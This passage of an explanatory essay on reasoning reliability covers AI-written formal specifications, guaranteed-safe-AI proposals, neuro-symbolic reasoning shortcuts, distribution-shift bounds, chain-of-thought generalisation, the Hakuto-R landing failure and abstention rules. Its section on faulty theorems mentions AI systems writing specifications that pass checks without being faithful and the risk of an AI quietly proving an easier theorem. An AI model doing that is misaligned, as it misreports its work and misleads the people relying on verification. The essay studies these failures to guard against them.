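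"Does not crash" is also a weak specification. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would meet it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the remaining errors, in which software breaks unwritten rules about what it should do. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so fuzz tests miss them, and a specification made from a fuzz test will generally miss them too. Excluding them requires a specification of the right answer. Most software has none, but the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib had the published standard for the format, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the program conforms to it.

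### Theorems that do not say what was meant

When an AI system writes the specification as well as the proof, a mistake in the specification is easy to overlook. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from a study by Cornish and colleagues. The researchers gave an AI system a deliberately wrong piece of algebra to translate into formal logic: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system produced this statement:

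*for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51*

No natural number x makes 3ˣ equal to 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The "if" part is never true, so the statement has no counterexample, and a checker will accept a proof of it even though the step it was translated from is false. Cornish and colleagues found errors of this kind in every specially trained translator they tested, and the translators that were best at formalising correct statements were the worst affected.

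Models of existing software can also be wrong without failing any check. In another test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd implements Raft. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such models, when written by leading AI systems, scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the actual code.

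Estimates of how often this happens vary with the task and the judge. The computer accepted 89.5 percent of one AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. ScienceToStartup summarises a test on programs in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems, while a stricter scoring method accepted 81.3 percent. Using another AI model as the judge helps only partly, since such judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in one study.

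Some faults are easy to test for. One can check whether a theorem's conditions are impossible by trying to prove something absurd from them. For example, "x is a natural number and 3ˣ = 5" lets one prove that 3ˣ⁺² is 0, which is false for every natural number x. One can also break the program on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet.

*Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) recommends keeping the statements of theorems in separate files and using tools that compare each finished proof with its statement. This stops an AI system from quietly proving an easier theorem instead. It doesn't help if the original statement was wrong, so a person who knows what the program is for still has to read the statement.

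### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of proof to what AI systems do in the world. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a probability, for example that the chance of a harmful outcome is below some limit.

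The obvious objection, which is Smith's, is that the proof does not show that the world model is right. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody has models or measurements good enough to support strong guarantees about the dangers people most want to exclude, such as an AI system helping to make a new pathogen. Software verification can rely on models of processors, which people designed to be predictable, but a world model for a general-purpose AI system would have to cover biology and human behaviour.

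Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model, and they want that model to represent uncertainty. A model that covers every possibility that matters need not predict exactly what will happen. For example, if the model of the robot with slipping wheels allows any slip from 0 to 2 percent, the robot is between 23.52 and 24 m along after 48 turns of the wheels, so we can prove that it has not hit a wall at 25 m. But the proof does not apply if the robot slides forwards because someone has tilted and waxed the floor.

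When a task is narrow and its surroundings are controlled, engineers can list what the proof's model leaves out and prevent it from happening, and the proof may then be very useful. They have no comparable way to tell what the model leaves out for an AI system that advises millions of people.

A stronger proof cannot make up for a doubtful world model. Suppose a proof establishes that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million if the world model is adequate, and there is a 99 percent chance that it is. The upper limit on the overall chance of a catastrophe is then about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is inadequate. Improving the proof's bound to one in a billion would barely change that figure, but halving the chance that the model is inadequate would roughly halve it.

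## Learned inference outside the conditions it was learned in

Nobody can model every street a car may drive along, so engineers usually let a system learn from examples. It can learn the concepts that a fixed logic operates on, the rules of inference, or a whole reasoning procedure. A distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned in and those people use it in, affects each differently.

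| What the system learns | Example | What a shift can do |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Which images count as "pedestrian" | The inference stays valid, but a symbol that stands for the wrong thing begins to matter |
| Rules | "Falling pressure brings rain" | The rule fails more often than it used to |
| A procedure | Solving problems step by step in words | The steps themselves may stop being valid |

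### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose a car has a neural network that detects pedestrians and red lights, and a program that applies the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go". Researchers call this combination neuro-symbolic. Engineers usually train such a system on images labelled only with the right action, because labelling every object in every image is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a car to explain reasoning shortcuts, in which a network gives the right answers from wrongly learned concepts.

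Suppose the network's two concepts are swapped, so that it outputs "pedestrian" when there is a red light and "red light" when there is a pedestrian.

| Pedestrian present | Red light present | Network reports | Rule gives | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | neither | go | go |
| no | yes | "pedestrian" | stop | stop |
| yes | no | "red light" | stop | stop |
| yes | yes | both | stop | stop |

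The car acts correctly in every row, so even a training set covering every combination would not reveal the swap. The network has in effect given the two symbols a different interpretation, and the rule about stopping is correct under both.

Now suppose engineers install the same network in an ambulance, which has an extra rule for emergencies. On an emergency call, the ambulance approaches someone crossing a road that has no traffic lights. Its program reasons:

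1. There is a red light and no pedestrian.
2. This is an emergency.
3. In an emergency, the ambulance may go if there is no pedestrian.
4. So the ambulance may go.

The inference is valid but the conclusion is false, and which premise is false depends on how the words are interpreted. If they have their ordinary meanings, line 1 is false. If "pedestrian" stands for red lights, as it does in the network, line 1 is true but line 3 is false, because it allows the ambulance to go whenever there is no red light, even if someone is in the road.

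The swap can mislead people even before anyone adds the emergency rule. When the original car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will be that there was a red light. If engineers prove that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian, they have actually proved that it stops for red lights.

### What makes shortcuts possible

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training examples, the training objective, and the range of concepts the network can learn.

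What a network learns depends on its examples. Suppose it must learn to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Sixty readings of the four digits fit these examples, because 10 ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and 6 add up to 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5, which then fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

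More examples would not help the car, because its rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. It also proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Checking each pair of concepts for a possible swap is not enough, because a task can rule out every swap and still allow a longer cycle, in which A stands for B, B for C and C for A.

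The network's design also affects how many shortcuts are possible. Suppose the task is to tell whether two handwritten bits differ. If the network processes both images together, it can label the four possible pairs in 16 ways that always lead to the right answer, and 15 of these are shortcuts. If it has to process each image separately and by the same method, the only shortcut is to label every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

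Engineers can also change the training objective, for example by requiring the network to redraw each image from the concept it assigned. This prevents the network from assigning the same concept to two different digits, since it could not then redraw both correctly. But a network that consistently swaps the concepts for 0 and 1 can still redraw both digits correctly.

### One labelled image per concept

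Networks do take such shortcuts in experiments. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a task that gives pairs of handwritten digits with their sums. Training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. The even pairs are 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8, in either order. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 8 as 7, and both 4 and 6 as 5 gets all of these sums right. But if it reads odd digits correctly, it will add 4 and 3 and get 8, because it reads the 4 as 5.

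With one standard training method, the system got 99 percent of the sums right but identified only 8 percent of the digits correctly, no better than guessing, so checking only the sums would not have revealed the problem.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's remedy needs one labelled image for each digit. The network turns every image into a point in an abstract space, and the point for a labelled image serves as that digit's prototype. The probability that a new image shows a given digit rises as its distance *d* from that digit's prototype shrinks, in proportion to exp(−*d*²). During training, the network's readings must therefore give the right sums and also be consistent with how closely the images resemble the labelled ones.

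This raised the share of correctly identified digits from 8 to 98 percent, with 97 percent of the sums still right. Labelling every 4 and every 9 in the training set, which takes far more work, reached only 30 percent. Training the network beforehand on many altered copies of the ten labelled images reached 52 percent. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains why so few labels can be enough. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and a labelled image of each digit gives the network a reason to prefer one pair, which the sum alone does not.

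The method assumes that images of the same concept resemble one another more than they resemble other images, which is fair for digits but less so for street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested it on real driving images with 21 concepts, labelling 126 of the images. The system's F1 score for concepts rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly reported concepts. Its accuracy in choosing actions fell from 77 to 63 percent.

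The driving data are part of the problem. Annotators marked a pedestrian only when the pedestrian was the reason for stopping, so two images of people crossing a road could have different labels. Only 116 of about 16,000 training images had a person marked as an obstacle.

Engineers can find out which concepts to distrust without labelling them. Marconato and colleagues describe a method that trains five to ten networks to reach the right actions while encouraging them to learn different concepts. The networks disagree about the concepts that the rules and examples do not determine. In the driving task, they disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights. Engineers can then see which concepts are worth paying to label, though the method does not correct the concepts itself.

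### When the rule is learned too

If the system also has to learn the rule, it can combine wrong concepts with a wrong rule. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained systems to tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs had two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The test used pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one, which the systems had never seen.

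A system could solve the training task by representing every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0, then subtracting the second number from the first:

| Pair | Difference | Correct answer (1 if the sum is odd) |
|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd | −1 | 1 |

Subtraction gives the right answer for every kind of pair in the training set but the wrong answer for the missing kind. In the experiment, one system's F1 score for its answers fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of pair to 0.01 on the new kind, far below what guessing would achieve. Labelling every digit raised the score on new pairs only to 0.40, because the system could still learn a wrong rule about digits it had read correctly. Training it on examples of the correct rule without labelling the images did not help, but combining those examples with digit labels raised the score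 to 0.97.

Learning the rule also makes many more shortcuts possible. For a version of this task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the system learns it. As a check, they trained systems on all kinds of pairs to report the sum itself, a task that provably has no shortcuts. Most of these systems learned both the digits and the rule of addition well.

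### A bound on errors in a new setting

A system with the right concepts and a rule that worked well where it was learned can still do badly elsewhere. PAC semantics gives guarantees only for further cases from the same distribution. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) proves a bound on a classifier's error when the distribution changes.

Suppose a learner chooses a rule *h* from some family of rules that answer a yes-or-no question. Let e_old(*h*) be the share of cases in the old setting that *h* gets wrong, and e_new(*h*) the share in the new setting. Then

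e_new(*h*) ≤ e_old(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

The first term on the right is the error in the old setting, which the learner can estimate from its labelled examples.

The term ½*d* measures how far apart the two settings are by comparing how often rules in this family disagree in each. Any two rules have a rate of disagreement in each setting, and ½*d* is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair in the family. Measuring it requires cases from both settings but no correct answers, because one can see whether two rules disagree without knowing which is right.

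The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors of *h*\* in the old and new settings, where *h*\* is the rule in the family that makes this sum smallest. If λ is large, no rule in the family has a low error in both settings.

The proof takes three steps:

1. In the new setting, whenever *h* is wrong, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So e_new(*h*) is at most e_new(*h*\*) plus the rate at which *h* and *h*\* disagree there.
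2. This rate of disagreement is at most ½*d* higher than in the old setting, by the definition of *d*.
3. In the old setting, *h* and *h*\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree in at most e_old(*h*) + e_old(*h*\*) of the cases. Adding everything up gives the bound.

To illustrate the terms, suppose the driver who trusts the car to start considers only rules of the form "the car starts unless the temperature is below *t*". In the old town the temperature never fell below −5 °C and the car always started, so the driver settled on "the car always starts", a rule with no lower limit.

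In one case, the driver moves to a colder town and keeps the same car, whose battery fails below −10 °C. In the new town, 20 percent of mornings are colder than −10 °C, another 10 percent are between −10 and −5 °C, and the rest are like mornings in the old town. In another case, the driver stays in the old town but switches to a car with a weak battery, which fails below 2 °C. The old town is colder than that on 25 percent of mornings.

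| Change | Old error | ½*d* | λ | Bound | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colder town, same car | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Same town, weaker battery | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the colder town, λ is zero because the rule "the car starts unless it is below −10 °C" is right in both places. The driver could have foreseen the danger by comparing the two towns' temperature records. With the weaker battery, the temperatures are unchanged, so comparing records would not reveal the danger. On the 25 percent of mornings below 2 °C, the old car starts and the new one does not, so any rule based on temperature alone is wrong about one of the cars.

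To estimate λ, the driver needs correct answers from the new setting, and can get them only by turning the key in the new car. Unlabelled data cannot replace these answers, because two new settings can have the same temperatures and differ only in whether the car starts. The assumption that λ is small is therefore a premise about the world, and it can be false.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so the new error can be zero even when the distance is large. For example, a program that adds correctly makes no errors when its inputs change from two-digit to three-digit numbers.

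### Step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

Language models learn procedures as well as concepts and rules. One such procedure is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* whether these steps are inference or imitation of patterns in the training data. They trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data.

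The models transformed short strings of letters using two operations. "Shift" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem consisted of a string and a sequence of operations, and the model had to write the intermediate string and the final one.

On sequences from training, the models got everything right. On a new combination of familiar operations, they got the whole solution right 0.01 percent of the time, and on problems with an operation they had never met, they never did. The steps and the answers often came apart:

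| Sequences in training | Sequence in the test | Steps right | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| shift–shift, shift–move, move–shift | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–move, move–shift, move–move | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–move | move–shift | 0% | 100% |
| move–shift | shift–move | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues explain the errors by saying that the model imitates the closest sequence in its training. Shifting APPLE twice gives NCCYR and then APPLE again. A model that continues as it would for shift–move writes NCCYR correctly, but then writes CCYRN instead of APPLE.

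Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or remove letters to make four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Inserting a stray symbol into a problem did more harm than deleting or replacing an existing one. The researchers found similar trends in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and in two larger public models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, that they trained further on the same kind of problem.

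These results support a narrower claim than the word "mirage" suggests. A model trained from scratch can learn an operation only from examples, so its failure on an operation absent from its training data shows a lack of information rather than a lack of reasoning. A person who had never learned what "move" means would fail too. The failure on move–move is stronger evidence of a reasoning failure, because the training data showed what "move" does in other combinations.

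When Zhao and colleagues added unfamiliar sequences to the training data, the models generally learned them quickly, even when the sequences made up only about 1.5 of every 10,000 examples. The researchers take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It also suggests that the models had already learned most of what the new sequences required.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on error after a shift. Their bound has no term like λ because their distance compares whole problems together with their solutions, which already includes any change in the right answers. For the driver with the weak battery, this distance is 0.25 instead of zero, but the driver still has to turn the key to measure it. Like Ben-David's, their bound is an upper limit, so it cannot show that a model must fail far from its training data, which the experiments have to establish for each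 model.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that strings of letters lack much of the richness of ordinary language. Models larger than theirs also learn from far more varied data, and some, including the small Qwen model that Deveci and colleagues trained, have gone well beyond the problems they trained on. Claude's proofs about software libraries show that a current model can produce very long series of valid steps on new problems.

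Performance can still decline as problems get harder. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, solved fewer of the complex problems in *ArgGYM* than of the simple ones. That decline was gradual, whereas performance in the letter experiments collapsed from 100 percent to almost nothing. Nobody outside the companies that develop these models can say how far such problems lie from the training data, because the companies do not publish that data. Zhao and colleagues say this makes it hard to test their account precisely.

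### Invalid steps and misread problems

Language models reach wrong answers both by taking invalid steps and by reasoning validly about a different problem from the one they were given. These two faults need different remedies.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, studied invalid steps with problems like this one:

1. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
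2. Sally has a king.
3. So Mary has an ace.

About 60 percent of people accept the conclusion, but it doesn't follow, because John may have a queen and another player a jack while Sally happens to have a king. According to the theory the researchers used, people treat the first line as a question about which alternative is true, and they drop the second alternative too early because "Sally has a king" seems to match the first.

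The researchers used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a specific fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. Among models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, a larger share of the wrong answers tended to match the predicted fallacies, though the correlation was modest (0.36). A model's score did not correlate with how often its answers were logically correct.

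The better models' mistakes looked more like people's, but this does not mean that those models reason worse. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, date from early 2025, and the researchers limited the reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thinking, or a few pages. They also chose only problems on which the theory predicts a mistake, so the results do not show how often models make mistakes in general.

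The conclusion about Mary can also come from a different reading of the first line. Someone might take it to describe two complete situations, with kings only in the first. On that reading, Sally's king rules out the second situation, and the inference is valid. To tell which fault occurred, we can ask the reasoner whether Sally could have a king if John has a queen and someone else has a jack. A reasoner that answers yes but still concludes that Mary has an ace has reasoned invalidly, while one that answers no has reasoned validly from an unusual reading.

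In the letter problems, a model trained only on shift–move misreads move–shift as shift–move. When asked to apply move–shift to APPLE, it writes NCCYR and then CCYRN, which are the correct steps for shift–move. The final answer is right only because the two operations give the same result in either order, so a test that checked only answers would miss the error. If the order mattered, as it does for reversing a string and moving its first letter to the end, the same misreading would give a wrong answer.

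Models can also reach a right answer with no intermediate inference. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Jiang and Bansal of questions meant to require two facts. One question asks which city in the Orange Free State was the birthplace of the man who wrote *The Lord of the Rings*. A model is supposed to identify the writer as Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein, but it can find Bloemfontein simply because the name appears beside "Orange Free State" in the text. For a writer whose birthplace the text did not tie to such a phrase, the same habit could lead to a wrong city.

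A proof checker can detect invalid steps once someone has translated the problem into logic. Given the two premises about the card players, it would reject the inference that Mary has an ace. But it would not detect a misreading made during translation. If the translation had turned move–shift into shift–move, the checker would accept both of the model's steps, and someone would have to compare the translation with the original problem to find the mistake.

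## Recognising that a conclusion is out of scope

A person can catch a misreading by comparing a translation with the original problem, but a lander has to decide on its own whether to act on a conclusion. That conclusion may be out of scope, meaning that the lander derived it correctly but in a situation where its reasoning isn't valid. Rechecking the steps won't reveal this, because the steps are correct. The lander can instead test the conclusion against what is possible, derive it again by another route, compare the present input with past ones, or estimate how likely the conclusion is to be right. Each of these checks relies on premises that can also be false.

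### Limits on the conclusion

The simplest check compares a conclusion with the range of possible values. An altitude above the ground can't be negative (a rule that Schiaparelli's software lacked), and a robot can't be 30 m along a 26 m corridor. The check takes little effort, and its designer doesn't need to foresee what will go wrong.

However, it catches only impossible conclusions, and most false conclusions are possible. The robot with slipping wheels computed a position that was wrong but still inside its corridor, and the Thule radar could place the moon at a plausible distance for a missile.

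Narrower limits catch more errors but also reject more correct values. A weather station that discards any temperature above the local record will work well until a new record is set, and then it will discard a correct reading. Limits on how fast a value can change have the same weakness unless physics guarantees them. Physics limits how fast a lander can fall, but its distance to the ground below can change by kilometres in a moment if the ground is steep enough.

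### Agreement between independent routes

Checking a result with a second method can expose an error even when the wrong value is within the possible range. If each method is wrong in 10 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1 percent, and even then they may disagree. If their errors have a common cause, agreement is much weaker evidence that the result is right. For example, Ariane 5's two inertial units ran the same software and failed at almost the same time.

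*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of check on four language models from late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and gave no final answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers, calculated from the published scores.

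| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than correct ones, but every model lost some correct answers. The check compared two answers from the same model, so it misses a mistake that the model makes every time.

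### A correct altitude rejected

When two routes to an answer disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, because its software relied on the wrong route.

The lander tried to touch down inside the moon's Atlas crater on 25 April 2023 (26 April in Japan). Its software estimated the altitude from an inertial measurement unit, and a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. According to SpaceNews, the two figures had come to agree before the lander crossed the crater's rim. The ground dropped by about 3 km at the rim, and the rangefinder's reading rose by the same amount. ispace (2023) explained that the software had a filter that rejected any reading too far from its own estimate, so it classified the rangefinder as faulty and ignored its data from then on.

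The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, when its estimated altitude reached zero. It was actually about 5 km up. It went on sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s. (The 3 km jump doesn't account for the whole 5 km. An inertial estimate accumulates errors when nothing corrects it, which may explain some of the rest.)

The filter's reasoning was valid:

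1. If the rangefinder is working, its reading is close to the estimate.
2. The reading is about 3 km from the estimate.
3. So the rangefinder is not working.

Line 1 is reasonable over flat ground, and ispace had first planned to land on a plain, Lacus Somniorum. It moved the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021. Its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company chose the final target only a month before the launch in December 2022.

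The filter was designed to guard against a broken sensor, and it might have saved a lander that had one. Its usefulness depends on the terrain. As an illustration, suppose that 1 percent of rangefinders fail during a landing and that a failed one has a 10 percent chance of producing a 3 km jump. The table's figures for a working sensor are also illustrative.

| Ground below | Chance of a 3 km jump if the sensor works | Chance that the sensor has failed, given the jump |
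|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Crater rim | certain | 0.1% |

The same reading is strong evidence of a fault when taken over the plain but almost no evidence of one when taken at the rim. A map of the ground along the route would have let the software distinguish the two cases.

The filter also excluded the rangefinder permanently. A failed sensor is unlikely to produce readings that keep falling smoothly as the lander descends, so a filter that rechecked the rangefinder after a few seconds might have restored it. The lack of a touchdown was further evidence of the error, because a lander descending at 1 m/s from a few metres up should reach the ground within seconds.

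Hakuto-R's designers, like Schiaparelli's, had prepared for a faulty distance sensor but not for a faulty estimate. Accepting every reading would have left Hakuto-R vulnerable to broken sensors, so the filter's designers had to weigh the harm of accepting a false reading against the harm of rejecting a true one.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A system could also check whether its current situation resembles the ones it learned from or its engineers tested. If the software had compared the terrain with the terrain in its simulations, it would have detected that a crater rim was unfamiliar. Machine learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The system trains only on familiar kinds of input, and it must then classify new inputs of those kinds correctly and flag all others.

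Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), examined when a system can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They call the task learnable if some training method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as one likes to the best rule available, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. They proved that the task is not learnable in general.

One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from a familiar or an unfamiliar source. Suppose an app learns to name butterflies from photographs, and a species missing from its training looks exactly like a familiar one. The app makes fewer errors by giving the familiar name where the lookalike is rare, but does better to flag the photograph where the lookalike is common. The training photographs never include the lookalike, so the app cannot learn from them which choice is better, however many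 there are.

The task can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of rules that have limited complexity, can flag any given input, and include rules that accept infinitely many inputs. Roughly, any limited sample of familiar inputs leaves gaps, and an unseen input in a gap may or may not be of the familiar kind. For standard fully connected neural networks, they show that the task without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but learning the task may still require an impractical number of examples, because the definition of "learnable" sets no limit on how many a system may need.

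Fang and colleagues also found that detection can work under some conditions, such as when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the impossibility results to systems that only rank inputs by how familiar they look.

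The theory may be more pessimistic than practice requires. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detection works reasonably well in practice. When they relax the requirement that the same number of examples be enough for every case, several of the negative results become positive. This helps a designer who can keep collecting examples, but it doesn't show whether a lander in mid-descent has had enough of them.

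Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not identify the domain of validity. A correct adding program stays right on unfamiliar numbers, so flagging them would lead us to reject correct answers. The driver's old rule failed for the car with the weak battery even though the temperatures were familiar.

### Chow's rule

Because none of these checks is conclusive, a system often has to choose between accepting an uncertain conclusion and abstaining. Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces to a 1957 paper, gives the policy with the lowest expected loss if the system knows how likely each conclusion is to be right.

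Suppose a correct conclusion costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. Let p be the probability that the conclusion is right.

1. Accepting the conclusion costs 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p.
2. Abstaining costs c.
3. Accepting is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c.

If the loss from abstaining, c, is 0.1, the system should accept a conclusion when its probability of being right, p, is at least 0.9. At p = 0.95, accepting has an expected loss of 0.05, half the loss from abstaining. At p = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, not its exact value.

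A higher threshold lowers the error rate among accepted conclusions, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers. The table shows the expected results with c = 0.1 for 1,000 cases, of which 500 have p = 0.99, 200 have p = 0.95, 200 have p = 0.8 and 100 have p = 0.5.

| Accept if p is at least | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
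| 0 | 100% | 105 | 10.5% | 105 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 55 | 6.1% | 65 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | 45 |
| 0.97 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 55 |

The total penalty is lowest at a threshold of 0.9, as the rule implies. The strictest threshold produces the fewest errors but a higher total penalty, because it discards 200 conclusions that are 95 percent likely to be right. For cases where nobody can assign a penalty to abstaining, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives. A designer can set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum share of cases to answer and make as few errors as possible.

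All this assumes that the probabilities are correct. They usually come from the same model that produced the conclusion, and if the situation is outside the model's domain of validity, its probabilities may be as wrong as its answers. Suppose that after a distribution shift, only 70 percent of the 500 conclusions to which the model assigns a probability of 0.99 are right. The system still accepts all 500, and 150 of them are wrong, whereas abstaining on them would have been only as bad as 50 errors. Raising the threshold to 0.97 makes the results worse, because it removes the 200 conclusions at 0.95, which are still reliable, and keeps the 500 at 0.99, which are not.

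*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an extreme example, a language model that runs on users' own devices. On factual questions, the model's confidence stayed near 100 percent almost regardless of whether its answers were correct, so nearly any confidence threshold would have accepted nearly every answer.

Engineers can correct a model's probabilities by comparing them with known outcomes, but the correction is itself learned and has its own domain of validity. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked small language models whether their own answers were correct, converted their replies into corrected probabilities and applied a threshold outside the model. With a threshold of 0.5, this method worked better than letting the models decide whether to answer, but only when the correction was learned from the same questions used in the test. When Moon applied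 a correction learned from one set of trivia questions to another set, with a threshold of 0.75, the method did worse than offering the models the option to abstain.

### Doubt about the argument itself

A probability calculated within an argument leaves out the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. Let X be an event, such as a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about X is sound. Then

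P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues use "sound" a little more loosely than logicians do, since they require theories and models only to be accurate enough for the purpose.

Suppose a safety report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. There is a 10⁻³ chance that the report's argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻². Then

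P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The result is 10,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had calculated 10⁻¹² instead, the result would hardly change. (The earlier calculation about a proof with a doubtful world model was a worst case of the same formula, with P(X|not A) set to 1.)

Records of past errors give a rough idea of P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. From this, Ord and colleagues consider 10⁻³ a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation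 in a risk assessment.

Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a flaw. One analysis of whether a particle collider could produce a dangerous form of matter took about 30 steps to reach an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year on the risk. If each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

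Ord and colleagues recommend checking the theory, the model and the calculation separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was inadequate. Nobody knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

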